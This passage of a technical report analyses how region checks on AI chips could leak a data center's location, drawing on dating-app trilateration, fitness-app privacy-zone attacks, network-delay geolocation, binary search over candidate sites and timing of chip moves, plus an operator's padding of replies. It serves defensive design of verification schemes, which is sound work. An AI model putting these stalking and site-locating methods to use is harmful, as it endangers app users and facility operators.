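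Hoang and colleagues tested only their own accounts, with a single target phone at Kyoto University, and present maps instead of accuracy statistics. Their study alone would be weak evidence, but Polakis and colleagues had already measured the same kind of attack on Grindr (see the first table). In 2023, the KU Leuven team found that Grindr still sorted users by distance. By then, one account was enough to recover a hidden distance, even in countries such as Egypt, where Grindr hides every user's distance for safety.

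A chip's location record could have the same flaw. If a log omits the distances but lists the landmark servers in order of response time, a reader can still infer something about which servers are close to the building.

### Following people for weeks

Most of these experiments used invented users, but Li and colleagues tracked 30 volunteers in China, Japan and the United States for three weeks through WeChat, Momo and Skout. Each app showed distances only down to a stated limit of precision, and the researchers could vary only the position they reported. They first measured accuracy in separate tests that started the moment a volunteer reported a true position.

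| App | Stated limit | Average error | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat | 100 m | 51 m | 74 |
| Momo | 10 m | 26 m | 119 |
| Skout | About 800 m | 129 m | 156 |

The attack located users more precisely than the limit on WeChat and Skout, but not on Momo. Momo's limit was already so fine that errors in the phones' own positions could account for much of the difference. The attack's starting distance from the target hardly mattered. In one demonstration, the researchers started with three false positions in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu and located a user in Buffalo, New York, in five rounds.

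More than 80% of the attacks finished within 20 minutes. Most of that time was spent waiting for the app, which took between 20 and 55 seconds per question, so a 20-minute attack allowed about 22 questions on Momo, 30 on WeChat and 60 on Skout. Polakis and colleagues dismiss these attacks as too slow and too coarse for most uses in a city. When they attacked Skout themselves two years later, the defense was stronger because the app now used noise as well as rounding. They still reduced the average error from 129 m to 37 m. A defense that looks adequate against the first published attack may not last, though this improvement took hundreds of extra questions.

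The three weeks of tracking produced 3,395 estimated positions. People are easiest to locate at places they keep returning to, and the researchers could use these positions to identify many of the places that volunteers visited most, such as home and work, although not always in the right order.

An attacker also does not have to choose one victim in advance. Ding, Peddinti and Ross monitored midtown Manhattan through WeChat for seven days and collected location information on 1,745 users (*Stalking Beijing from Timbuktu*, 2014).

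### Hidden circles around homes

Runners and cyclists publish maps of their routes on fitness apps, and a route that starts at home would reveal the address. Some apps therefore offer to hide the part of each route inside a privacy zone, a circle around the home. An attacker can't query the app about the circle, but can see where each published route stops at its edge.

Three of those stopping points are enough to find the center of a simple circle. Suppose one route stops at a street corner, another stops 800 m east of that corner, and a third stops 600 m north of it. Only one circle passes through all three points. It has a radius of 500 m, and its center is 400 m east and 300 m north of the corner. If the app centered the circle on the runner's front door, the door is at that point. The runner reveals more by going out in several directions, and a larger circle doesn't prevent this, since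 three points still determine its center. Real routes are messier, because they follow streets and a position recorded every few seconds may miss the exact edge.

In their survey of earlier work, Dhondt and colleagues list two studies of fitness apps as successful attacks. Hassan, Hussain and Bates (2018) fitted shapes to published routes, and a 2022 study by members of the KU Leuven team, *A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away*, used probability estimates. Dark Reading's *Swipe Right for Data Leaks* (2024) reports that the team's fitness research identified how apps such as Strava leak sensitive locations.

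For data centers, the boundary of the permitted area can itself reveal the site if it is drawn around the building. If a license allowed chips only within 50 km of their approved site, and the region check used exactly that circle, anyone who saw the boundary could find the site at its center without running any checks. A country's border alone would not reveal the site, because it isn't drawn around any one building.

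The fitness attacks also required no queries, because the attacker used records that other people had already published. A thief with a copy of a verifier's logs would likewise work from existing records.

### Where the comparison with data centers breaks down

A thief with the logs would be worse off than the researchers who attacked dating apps. The researchers could claim to be anywhere, get a result within seconds or minutes, and use it to choose the next position. The thief would have only the results of checks that someone else chose, made from landmark servers at real locations. Polakis and colleagues expect that verifying users' real locations could seriously hamper their attack on such apps.

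The verifier itself has more freedom, because it can change its landmarks, regions and distance thresholds, and an adjustable threshold was enough to locate users on Hinge and Hily. But the verifier is restrained by the fact that the operator knows who it is. A dating app user cannot tell that a stranger has asked about them 50 times, whereas an operator can count the requests that reach its chips and complain or refuse to answer if they look excessive.

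The accuracy figures should not be applied to delay-based checks. The apps used satellite coordinates, so the change from "nearby" to "not nearby" came at a sharp line. A landmark server estimates distance from network delay, and ordinary variation in that delay would hide a difference of a few meters. The phone attacks still indicate that delay-based checks from different positions can quickly narrow down a location if their answers are correct, but not how accurate those answers will be.

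The phone results do, however, suggest a risk for checks that test exact coordinates against an area. The draft standard by Krishnan and colleagues would allow such a check, and its answers could change as sharply at a boundary as those on Hinge. A zero-knowledge proof would conceal the coordinates but leave the boundary just as sharp, because the answer still has to be true.

A data center is an easier target than a phone user in one respect, because it doesn't move. The attack placed all of the simulated Facebook users within 5 m when they stood still, but only 40% within 110 m when they moved at 40 km/h. *Swarm*'s users were easier to follow, and the more thorough attack came within 10 m of 60% of them even at 60 km/h. *Location Proximity Attacks against Mobile Targets* criticizes research on location privacy for mostly assuming that people stay in one place. That assumption fits a data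 center almost perfectly, though it is a poor one for people. The paper also proves upper and lower bounds on the effort of finding someone who moves.

Because a data center stays in place, an answer about its location can be combined with one from three years later. Slowing the questions down therefore protects a data center less than it protects a person, whose location last spring reveals little about where they are today. At one question per quarter, the 20 or so questions that located a Facebook user would take about five years, and a data center may well still be there at the end.

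An attacker looking for a data center can also stop sooner, because a data center is easier to find from a rough location than a person is. An error of 500 m is often enough to hide a person in a city. But a building that holds thousands of AI chips is large and needs a heavy power supply and cooling equipment, so someone with satellite images could probably pick it out from the other buildings within 500 m.

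## What repeated delay measurements add

A single network timing, unlike the satellite coordinates that dating apps use, can make a chip look hundreds of kilometers farther away than it is. Repeating the measurement removes part of that error within minutes. The rest comes from the route of the cables and can remain no matter how many times the measurement is repeated.

### Why the fastest reply counts

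A round-trip time is a sum of delays:

round-trip time = 2 × cable length ÷ 200 km per ms + time in equipment + time in queues

The cable is at least as long as the straight line between landmark and chip, and the other two terms can't be negative. Every error therefore makes the chip look farther away than it is.

Averaging does not remove these errors. Suppose a clean reply takes 1 ms and queues add 2 ms on average, following an exponential distribution (usually a little, occasionally a lot). As the landmark collects more replies, their average approaches 3 ms, which puts the chip up to 300 km away instead of 100 km. The shortest of n replies is too long by only 2/n ms on average, which is 0.1 ms (10 km) for 20 replies and 0.01 ms (1 km) for 200.

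*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets computers in a blockchain network prove where they are. Each landmark sends 20 packets and keeps the smallest round-trip time. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) uses 200 packets for the same purpose. The *Location Verification for AI Chips* memo took its figure of 20 from *BFT-PoLoc*. When *BFT-PoLoc* models the extra delay as exponential, the most likely delay per kilometer is the smallest ratio of delay to distance in the data.

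The calculation above assumes that each packet's queuing delay is independent of the others. But twenty packets sent within a second or two may all wait at the same busy router, and may then provide little more information than one packet would. Checks spread over a day are more likely to catch the network when it is quiet.

### What repetition leaves behind

A detour lengthens the path of every packet that takes it, including the fastest. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 IAPS report, traces a packet that traveled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York by way of Stockholm and Munich. The direct distance is about 7,500 km, so measurements along that route would overstate it by at least 3,550 km, however many packets were sent.

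The effect is large on shorter routes too. In one of Sheng and colleagues' calibrations, servers that replied in 30 ms were about 400 to 1,500 km away, although the speed of light in fiber would allow up to 3,000 km. They attribute the spread to the layout of the cables and to which internet providers exchange traffic directly.

The value of a second measurement depends on how long detours last. In *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, Cho, Weinberg and colleagues compared one day of round-trip times among several hundred well-connected servers around the world. The minimum times from any two hours had a correlation of at least 99.5%. Single routes could still have shifted by several milliseconds, because the servers ranged from neighbors to opposite sides of the globe and differences that large keep the overall correlation high. Still, the result suggests that someone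 who already has a good minimum gains little by measuring again an hour later.

Delay measurements spread over months can reveal more than measurements taken close together. Cho and colleagues note that delays on long routes typically hold steady for hours or days, but no longer. A year-long log therefore contains many routes to the same building, and the most direct one sets the tightest limit on distance. The last stretch of cable, between the building and its internet provider, may stay the same throughout.

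### How close the measurements come

A verifier has to allow for an operator who delays replies on purpose, so it calculates the greatest distance that each delay permits. A searcher who believes the operator is honest can also use the likely minimum distance. Kohls and Diaz cite internet signal speeds of 22% to 67% of the speed of light in a vacuum, so a 4 ms round trip suggests a distance of roughly 130 to 400 km. The searcher then picks the point that best fits all the delays. The error in such estimates is a better guide to how much the delays reveal than the limits that a verifier can guarantee.

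Sheng and colleagues tested 450 measuring devices in the United States and calculated the maximum distance each could be from its claimed position. This distance was under 100 km for about 20% of the devices with 22 landmarks, 25% with 37, and 45% with 450. For the worst-connected 5%, it still exceeded 1,000 km with 450 landmarks. The team credits the gains to a wider mix of internet providers, which improves the conversion from delay to distance.

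Kohls and Diaz measured the error in best-guess locations for 943 European servers in Nym, a network for anonymous communication. They compared each server's delays with those of 40 or 80 others chosen at random. The median error was 60 km, but the average was 178 km because some estimates were very far off. Some of this error may come from the reference data, since the researchers knew only the town each server's owner had entered. When they compared 1,395 of these entries with a commercial database, the country differed in 9% of cases.

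The memo on AI chips overstates the precision of the American results by describing them as similar to the European ones, at around 100 km. Fewer than half the devices in the American test had a limit that tight.

Adding landmarks soon stops helping if they are in the wrong places. Going from 40 to 80 references changed Kohls and Diaz's median by less than 0.5 km. They had to choose references at random because members of the network might lie, but a verifier with trusted landmarks could use the nearest ones. According to a study that Cho and colleagues cite, a few nearby landmarks are enough to locate a target to within tens of kilometers.

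Checking whether a server is in the claimed country takes even fewer landmarks. Cho and colleagues tested whether 559 commercial servers were in the countries their owners claimed. Using 14 landmarks picked at random from a pool of 780, they reached the same verdict as with the whole pool 90% of the time. With about 250 well-chosen landmarks, they reached the same verdict every time. A verifier that uses many more landmarks than it needs to check the country may mostly be adding detail to its log.

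Other researchers report much smaller errors, usually by combining delay with other information. *A cheap and accurate delay-based IP Geolocation method using Machine Learning* (2023) combined delays from 373 public test servers with information about the target's region. The IAPS report says recent methods have a median error below 10 km, citing *SubvectorS_Geo* (2023), a neural network for locating IP addresses. *Adaptive IP geolocation framework for target network scenarios* uses delays, the network's layout, and machines at known locations whose IP addresses are close to the target's.

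| Source | Conditions | Reported error | Circle with that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A cheap and accurate delay-based IP Geolocation method using Machine Learning* | 373 test servers | 69 km average | 15,170 km² |
| Kohls and Diaz | 40 or 80 references per server, Europe | 60 km median | 11,310 km² |
| *SubvectorS_Geo* | "Excellent" landmark coverage, according to the IAPS report | Under 10 km median | Under 314 km² |
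| *Adaptive IP geolocation framework for target network scenarios* | Simulated tests in 11 Chinese cities | 4.13 km median | 54 km² |

The errors of 60 to 70 km identify a metropolitan area and its surroundings. The errors of 4 to 10 km identify part of a city, which someone could search for large buildings using satellite images. These errors are medians, though, so half the targets are farther from their estimated locations. None of the four errors is small enough to single out a building. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) mentions in passing, citing older work, that measurement can come within a few hundred meters. An error that small would be enough on its own to pick out a large data center.

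The best results may not carry over to every network. Some methods assume that machines with neighboring addresses are physically close, and Cho and colleagues cite two studies that found this no longer holds. But many of the devices in the American test ran on volunteers' connections. An AI data center probably has faster and more direct links, which would make it easier to locate, though no published test seems to have tried to locate one.

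### Unsteady answers near a border

Someone who sees only the yes-or-no answers can still profit from repetition, provided the site is close enough to a border for the answers to vary. Take a data center near the western border of the invented country. In each check, the verifier combines its timings into an estimated position and answers yes if that position is inside the country. Suppose the east-west error of the estimate follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ. If the site is d km inside the border, the verifier answers no only when the error carries the estimate more than d km to the west. It follows that

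share of yes answers = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard bell-curve value falls below a given number. The searcher can run this backward:

d = σ × Φ⁻¹(share of yes answers)

If σ = 30 km and 84 out of 100 answers are yes, the site is about 30 km from the border, because Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

The count of 84 is partly luck. If the true share is p, the observed share in n independent checks has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 3.67 percentage points here. Moving the site 1 km would change the true share by φ(1)/30, or 0.81 percentage points, where φ is the height of the bell curve. Dividing 3.67 by 0.81 gives an uncertainty of about 4.5 km. The general formula is

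uncertainty in d ≈ σ × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ (φ(d/σ) × √n)

A single position estimate has a standard deviation of 30 km, so 100 bare answers do far better than one full measurement.

| Distance inside the border | Share of yes answers | Uncertainty after 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 50% | 3.8 km |
| 15 km | 69% | 3.9 km |
| 30 km | 84% | 4.5 km |
| 60 km | 98% | 8.3 km |
| 90 km | 99.9% | Usually no variation to work with |

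Repeated checks can therefore reveal more when their answers vary than when they are all the same. A perfectly accurate check would return yes every time, whether the site was 30 km or 200 km from the border, so 100 answers would leave the whole country to search. With the noisy check, 84 yes answers out of 100 place the site between about 21 and 39 km from a border, with 95% confidence. A searcher who doesn't know which border has to consider all four, which leaves a frame of about 32,000 km² around the edge of the country, or 12% of its area. If all 100 answers had been yes, the searcher could conclude only that the site was at least 57 km inside the border, leaving a central square of about 158,000 km², or 60% of the country.

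As with the noise in dating apps, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many answers. The searcher also has to know σ, because an estimate that is 10% too high makes the site appear 3 km too far from the border, and more answers don't correct that error.

The bell curve is a reasonable model when landmarks surround the site and their errors partly cancel. A check that relies on one landmark needs a different formula because its errors are one-sided. If the chip's reply with no extra delay would arrive s ms before the limit for a yes, and the extra delay left in each check's minimum is exponential with a mean of m ms, the share of yes answers is 1 − e^(−s/m). When that share is 84%, s is about 1.83m. With m = 0.1 ms, s is about 0.18 ms, which corresponds to about 18 km. The searcher can therefore again work out a distance from yes-or-no answers.

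Sites near a border would also be measured the most. The memo recommends placing more landmarks along the borders of restricted countries and suggests adding secure satellite positioning for data centers close to a border. Both measures make sense for catching smugglers, but they produce the most detailed records about the sites whose answers already vary most. The memo's practice of judging a pattern over hours or days would help if the verifier released only the final verdict and kept the individual answers private.

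### Errors that every check shares

The 4.5 km figure depends on the 100 errors being independent, and errors in repeated delay measurements aren't. If the usual route to the building detours north, today's check and tomorrow's will probably both include that detour.

Suppose the 30 km error has two sources. A routing error with a standard deviation of 24 km stays the same in every check, and a fresh error with a standard deviation of 18 km changes each time. Together they make 30 km, because √(24² + 18²) = 30. Only the fresh error causes the answers to vary. If b is the shift that the routing error happens to produce, the share of yes answers is now

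Φ((d + b)/18)

If 84% of the answers were yes, the searcher would work out that d + b is about 18 km, with an uncertainty of 2.7 km. But the searcher wants d, and b is typically off by 24 km. A thousand more answers would shrink the 2.7 km uncertainty but not the 24 km error. The searcher might not notice that error, because the answers would look entirely consistent.

A slow access line makes the chip look too far from every landmark. If the landmarks surround the building, these errors push the location estimate in opposite directions and can partly cancel out, but if the landmarks are all on one side, the errors push it the same way. Kohls and Diaz saw this difference in simulations of European servers. In Spain, at the corner of the continent, 95% of the failed country checks involved landmarks that lay in one direction, compared with 20% in Romania, which has neighbors on more sides.

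By measuring over a long period, a searcher can reduce the part of the shared error that changes with the route. If the network used 16 unrelated sets of routes over several years, averaging across them would cut that part from 24 km to 6 km. Measuring the shared error directly may be quicker. The searcher finds a machine at a known address nearby that uses the same internet provider, measures the delay to it from the same landmark, and calculates how much farther away it appears than it is. Subtracting that excess from the chip's measured distance removes the effect of any detour the two routes share. This works only if the routes match, which outsiders may find hard to confirm.

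### Reading distance from encrypted traffic

Encrypting the messages doesn't hide any of this, because the distance is calculated from the time between a request and its reply. Cryptographic protocols called distance bounding let one device set an upper limit on how far away another is, usually within meters. Kohls and Diaz describe the main concern as a device or an intermediary that fakes a shorter distance. The signed replies in a region check likewise prevent a false reading, but whoever times the replies still gets the true one.

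Sending the verifier an encrypted "yes" or a zero-knowledge proof doesn't change that, as long as the landmark took the timing itself.

An eavesdropper on the traffic can locate the chip even more precisely than the landmark can. Suppose the chip is 100 km from the landmark along a straight cable, and an eavesdropper taps the cable 60 km from the landmark. The reply passes the tap 0.4 ms after the request, so the eavesdropper knows the chip is within 40 km of the tap, a circle of 5,027 km². The landmark's 1 ms round trip gives a circle of 31,416 km². The eavesdropper doesn't have to decrypt anything, only match replies to requests, which is easy when a landmark sends 20 requests in a row to one address.

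The time the chip spends on cryptography does little to hide its location. Kohls and Diaz propose that servers answer each probe with a hash, a short code that only someone with a shared secret can calculate. They point out that if the calculation takes a fairly constant time, whoever measures the delay can correct for it without losing accuracy. An eavesdropper could make the same correction.

Some location systems deliberately publish the delays they measure. In Kohls and Diaz's trial, each server posted its smallest round-trip times for anyone to download, with new results every 12 hours. Their scripts needed less than 120 ms to turn 40 such times into a location. Sheng and colleagues attach signed timings to each proof so that the public can check it. Publishing delays suits networks whose members announce where they are. If a region check for AI chips copied these systems, anyone could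 see the distances behind its answer and use the signatures to confirm that they were genuine.

An operator can try to hide its distance from a landmark by delaying its replies. Random delay works poorly because the landmark keeps only the smallest of its repeated measurements. A constant delay raises even the smallest measurement, but using the same delay for every landmark still conceals little. Suppose one landmark is 40 km away and another is 90 km away, with direct cables to both, so their round trips take 0.4 and 0.9 ms. If the operator adds 1 ms to each, the landmarks record 1.4 and 1.9 ms, and the 0.5 ms difference still shows that the chip is 50 km closer to the first.

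The operator would have to choose a different delay for each landmark. The landmark at the center of the invented country measured 1 ms, and the operator could add 1.5 ms to every reply it receives. The landmark would then measure 2.5 ms, which would show only that the chip was within 250 km. That circle covers 75% of the country and lies entirely inside it, so the region check would still return yes. But the invented country is unusually convenient, with a landmark in the middle and straight cables. On a real network, replies may already be too close to the check's limit to add that much delay. A verifier may also object, since Kohls and Diaz's system treats unexpectedly slow replies as a sign that a server is lying about its location.

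## How known sites, many chips and relocation speed the search

How well a site is hidden depends less on the size of the feasible area than on how many candidate sites it contains, meaning places where a large data center is already known or suspected to stand. Few places have the power, land and fiber that a large data center needs, and the owner usually has to apply for permits. An operator that pads its replies until they fit 75% of the country gains little if only three buildings there could hold its chips.

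### Counting buildings instead of square kilometers

If N candidate sites are equally likely and each answer halves the number left, the searcher needs

log₂(N) answers, rounded up to a whole number.

For 1,000 candidates, 10 questions are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Narrowing the invented country to 1 km² took 18 questions. The questions can also be ordinary. Each needs only a straight boundary with half of the remaining candidates on each side, and the boundary can run through farmland far from any of them.

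A list also helps a searcher who can't choose the questions. Suppose the candidates lie scattered at random across the invented country. Besides the true site, the feasible area then contains on average

(N − 1) × feasible area ÷ 262,144 km²

other candidates.

| Feasible area | Other candidates, list of 40 | Chance of no other | Other candidates, list of 1,000 | Chance of no other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
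| 31,416 km² (100 km circle) | 4.7 | Under 1% | 120 | Almost 0% |
| 11,310 km² (60 km circle) | 1.7 | 18% | 43 | Almost 0% |
| 1,024 km² (after eight halvings) | 0.15 | 86% | 3.9 | 2% |
| 54 km² (4.13 km circle) | Under 0.01 | 99% | 0.2 | 81% |

With 40 candidate sites, the area left after eight halvings contains only one of them about six times out of seven. If the list is complete, a lone candidate in the area must be the data center's site, even if the area covers several thousand square kilometers.

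Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, notes that many new data centers cluster near major power lines and fiber networks. Because real sites are not scattered at random, the table understates how many nearby sites a clustered data center could be mistaken for and overstates the number for an isolated one.

Network researchers already use lists of buildings this way. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018) tested whether 2,269 commercial proxy servers were in the countries their providers advertised. When the feasible area for a server covered two countries, the researchers looked up the known data centers inside it, and sometimes all of them were in one country. This check and network records together settled 353 doubtful cases, but 642 servers remained uncertain.

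*Mapping Peering Interconnections to a Facility* (2015) describes a method for finding the building where two networks physically connect. The method starts with a list of every building where they could do so, sometimes dozens. Measurements from more than 8,500 servers then show what kind of connection it is, which rules out some of the buildings, often all but one. But the method depends on public records of which networks are in which building, and an operator that wants to stay hidden would keep its name out of those records.

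The search is faster on average when some candidate sites are more likely than others. Suppose one site has a 50% chance of being the right one and 512 others share the rest equally. The searcher first asks whether the data center is in a small region around the most likely site. The search ends if the answer is yes and otherwise takes nine more questions. That is 5.5 questions on average, compared with nine or ten if all 513 sites were equally likely.

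### What public inventories cover and miss

Public lists of candidate sites have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, covered 13 sites in the United States with about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with an estimated 44%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates coverage at 45% as of November 6, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. By the end of that month the inventory had 99 sites, few enough to search with seven yes-or-no answers.

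The team finds sites through news, company announcements, permits and satellite images. Backup diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, and the application often gives the address. In a photograph, rows of generators, large cooling units and an electrical substation distinguish a data center from a warehouse. In one case the team knew only which county a company had built in. It scanned satellite images, noticed freshly cleared land, and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those at another of the company's data centers. A region check that narrowed a site to one county would give a searcher the same starting point.

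A site's size helps narrow down the candidates. Epoch AI estimates power by multiplying the chips' rated power by about 1.74, which allows for the rest of the equipment. Suppose a log shows 50,000 chips in one building, each rated at 1,000 watts. They need 50,000 × 1 kW × 1.74 = 87 MW, which rules out a 20 MW building. Epoch AI's power estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, so a careful searcher would keep every candidate with an estimate above 62 MW.

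The inventory probably still misses more than half of the world's AI capacity. Some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and many of the missing ones are smaller than 100 MW. The inventory also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. Some places don't publish permits online, and some buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also warns against relying only on permits and company publications. Most sites in the inventory are in the United States, but export rules concern chips that have left the country.

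A lone candidate is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Say the invented country has 40 listed sites with 45% of its chips, and the rest could be anywhere with equal probability. Before any checks, each listed site has a 45% ÷ 40 = 1.125% chance of holding a given chip. An area of 1,024 km² is 1/256 of the country, so the chance of an unlisted site there is 55% ÷ 256 = 0.215%. If the answers leave that area with one listed site in it, the site is the right one with probability

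1.125 ÷ (1.125 + 0.215) = 84%.

For an area of 11,310 km² the same calculation gives only 32%, and for 54 km² it gives 99%.

Even after picking the right candidate, a searcher may still have to find the right building, because Epoch AI groups buildings up to roughly 10 km apart into one data center. Epoch AI also often can't tell who uses the machines inside, and a log of region checks could reveal that.

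Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say one advantage of location checks on chips is that they might reveal only a general location. They also expect covert data centers to be hard to detect. If both are right, revealing only a general location mainly protects sites that nobody has listed yet.

### Thousands of chips in one building

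If a rule limited the verifier to one yes-or-no question per chip per year, the verifier could still ask 10,000 questions a year about a building with 10,000 chips, and 18 well-chosen ones would place the building within 1 km². Each chip's record would show at most one harmless answer, so the limit has to count questions per building.

Checking more chips helps locate the building only if the checks or their errors differ from chip to chip. Random noise added separately to each chip's result would average out over many chips, but a detour in the building's cable affects every chip equally.

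The searcher also has to know that the chips are in the same building. For example, if checks place one chip in the eastern half of the country and another in the northern half, a building that holds both is in the northeastern quarter. If the chips might be in different buildings, each check only narrows the location of its own chip to half the country.

Owner records are the simplest way to link chips to sites. The IAPS report *Location Verification for AI Chips* discusses a central registry of each chip's identifier, its buyer and where it is deployed. According to the report, regulators will probably prefer to monitor groups of chips, such as those with the same buyer or shipper. If a buyer has several data centers, knowing the buyer would still leave some doubt about which chips are where.

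Network records can remove much of that doubt, because chips behind one firewall may share an address or have neighboring ones, and their delays may also match. *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025) locates a cloud machine by looking for landmarks whose delays resemble its own, and it located a test machine near Paris to within about 23 km. The method assumes that two similar machines on the same network have the same round-trip time to a third. If that holds, matching delays to several landmarks suggest that two chips are close together.

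Simultaneous outages are harder to disguise. Suppose the verifier checks every chip daily and a group of chips misses the same three days in a year. If chips in another building also missed three random days, the chance that all three matched would be about 1 in 8 million. A regional blackout could hit two buildings at once, but news reports would show roughly where both are.

Combining results from linked machines doesn't always produce a consistent location. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* examines 20 servers with the same provider and neighboring addresses, almost certainly in one data center. Some of their feasible areas extended from Canada into the United States, but all of them covered part of Canada, so the team placed the whole group there. However, no single spot lay inside all 20 areas, so eliminating every spot that fell outside even one area would have left no possible sites.

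A false link does more damage because it can produce a map that looks correct. If the first of the 18 answers in the halving search came from a chip in another building, the search could end in the wrong half of the country with no sign of an error. Asking several chips each question and taking the majority answer would usually catch the error.

### What a move gives away

When a chip moves, a change in its answers can help locate both its old and new sites. If a check for whether it is in the eastern half of the country returns yes in March and no in April, its old site is east of the boundary and its new site is west of it. The IAPS report suggests watching for a sudden change in delay as a sign of a move, but warns that a new network connection can look the same.

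The searcher gains most when the operator has few sites. If an operator has six sites, three on each side of the boundary, a move from one to another has 6 × 5 = 30 possible combinations. A check result that switches from one side to the other reduces these to 3 × 3 = 9. Meanwhile, any chips left behind still respond to checks from the old site.

Travel time can narrow this further. *Preventing Velocity-based Linkage Attacks in Location-Aware Applications* (Ghinita, Damiani and colleagues, 2009) considers phone users who report only a region, such as a district. An attacker who knows a person's top speed can work out how far that person could have gone between two reports. The attacker extends the first region by that distance in every direction, and the person could only have reached the part of the second region that falls inside this larger area. Extending the second region in the same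 way narrows down where in the first region the person was.

Suppose the gap between the chips' last yes and first no leaves time for two hours of driving at 60 km/h. The two sites are at most 120 km apart, so each is within 120 km of the boundary. The search area in each half of the country shrinks from 131,072 km² to a strip of 61,440 km². If the searcher knows that the old site is the one in the halving example, about 44.5 km east of the boundary, the new site must be in an area of about 12,190 km².

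The later journal version, Ghinita, Damiani and colleagues' *Protecting Against Velocity-based, Proximity-based and External Event Attacks in Location-Centric Social Networks*, defines when two successive regions are safe to report. If the attacker doesn't know which places on the map matter, every point in either region must be within reach of some point in the other. If the attacker does know, every point in the first region must be within reach of every point in the second. The stricter condition suits data centers, because a searcher may have a list of candidates. For the two halves of the invented country, it requires a range of 724 km, the distance from corner to corner, or about 12 hours of driving at 60 km/h. The looser condition requires 256 km, or a little over 4 hours.

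Real moves probably meet the stricter condition without any deliberate effort. Workers have to dismantle, load, unload and reconnect the servers, so an outsider rarely knows how much of the gap was spent driving. In a country this small, most of the information would come from the change of site itself.

An operator worried about a quick move could wait longer before the chips answer from the new site. The operator wouldn't have to review the whole history, because Ghinita and colleagues prove that each report only has to be safe relative to the previous one, since distances add up along the way. They also suggest reporting a region that the person visited earlier, but a region check can't use that remedy because the answer would be false.

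### When the answer is missing

Waiting leaves a gap in the record, and the IAPS report lists chips that stop reporting as suspicious. A gap can also help reveal a chip's location. With three possible outcomes (yes, no and no result), a question can yield up to log₂(3), or 1.58 bits. If all three depended reliably on location, 12 questions instead of 18 could narrow the invented country to 1 km².

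A timeout usually only shifts the odds. Suppose the site is equally likely to be in the east or the west, and checks time out 20% of the time in the west, where connections are poor, but 2% of the time in the east. After one timeout, the west is ten times as likely as the east, a probability of 91%. If the timeout rate were the same everywhere, the searcher would learn nothing from a timeout. Ten timeouts in a row are not ten separate pieces of evidence if a single misconfigured firewall caused them all.

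Machines on the open internet often don't answer probes. Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, waited for automated scanners to contact their servers and timed the connections. When the team probed the 289,746 scanner addresses in return, 53% never answered. Firewalls could explain much of this, and a firewall setting need not depend on a machine's location. An operator that has agreed to region checks would open its firewall to the landmarks, so a timeout from its chips would be more unusual and perhaps more informative.

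An inconclusive result can narrow down a chip's location more than a yes. Suppose the verifier can place a chip only to within 50 km and reports "inconclusive" whenever that circle crosses the border. A yes then narrows the location to the central 169,744 km² of the invented country, while an inconclusive result narrows it to a 92,400 km² frame along the edge. Reporting inconclusive cases as yes would hide which of these areas the chip is in, but it would also let smuggled chips just across the border pass. Reporting them as no would accuse honest operators.

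With poorly placed landmarks, though, nearly every result would be inconclusive. Ye and colleagues got a median feasible area as large as a circle with a 427 km radius for scanners that contacted at least 20 of the researchers' servers. That is more than twice the size of the invented country, so such a result would barely narrow down a site's location within it.

A check can also fail because its measurements contradict each other. In the same experiment, the distance limits excluded every place on Earth for 11% of the addresses with enough measurements. The share rose from 7% with three or four servers to 36% with 20 or more. Ye and colleagues usually attribute this to a connection faster than any in their calibration or to a single address being used at several places. An AI data center with unusually direct links might often produce such contradictions, which a searcher could take as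 a hint to look near major fiber routes.

Refusals can be the most revealing responses. Suppose an operator refuses to answer only when the true answer is yes and giving it would narrow the site's possible area to less than 10,000 km². Anyone who knows this policy can then read a refusal as a yes. To avoid this, the operator has to decide whether to refuse without using the building's actual location.

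## Fixing landmarks and region boundaries in advance

A fixed question set specifies the landmarks, the distance limits around each one and the boundaries of any other regions, and the verifier uses only this set from the first check onward. On a map, these limits and boundaries divide the country into cells, and the answers to the whole set are the same for every place in a cell.

If the answers are exact and the site doesn't move, all of them together reveal only which cell the site is in. Repeating the same questions adds nothing, except where network delay makes answers near a boundary vary. This guarantee covers only yes-or-no answers, because a raw round-trip time from a landmark in effect gives the answer for every possible distance limit.

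### Counting the cells

One circle divides the map into two cells, its inside and its outside. A second circle can cross the first at two points, which divide the new circle into two arcs. Each arc splits an existing cell in two, so the map now has four cells. In general, the nth circle can cross each of the n − 1 earlier circles twice, which gives it up to 2(n − 1) arcs and adds as many cells. For m circles the total is at most

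2 + 2 × (1 + 2 + … + (m − 1)) = m² − m + 2.

MathWorld's *Plane Division by Circles* gives the same formula. The map reaches the maximum only if every pair of circles crosses at two points and no three circles pass through the same point.

| Circles | Most cells | Most bits, on average | Average cell in the invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 32,768 km² |
| 10 | 92 | 6.5 | 2,849 km² |
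| 20 | 382 | 8.6 | 686 km² |
| 50 | 2,452 | 11.3 | 107 km² |

Fifty fixed circles therefore tell fewer places apart than 12 adaptive questions, which can distinguish 4,096. The circles may distinguish even fewer than the formula gives, because it counts separate patches of the map as different places even when they share the same answers.

Each distance limit at a landmark counts as a separate circle. Circles with the same center never cross, which slightly lowers the maximum number of cells. Ten landmarks with five limits each give 50 circles, and 100 pairs of those circles share a center. Each of those pairs would otherwise add two cells, so the maximum falls from 2,452 to 2,252.

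### Testing the smallest cell

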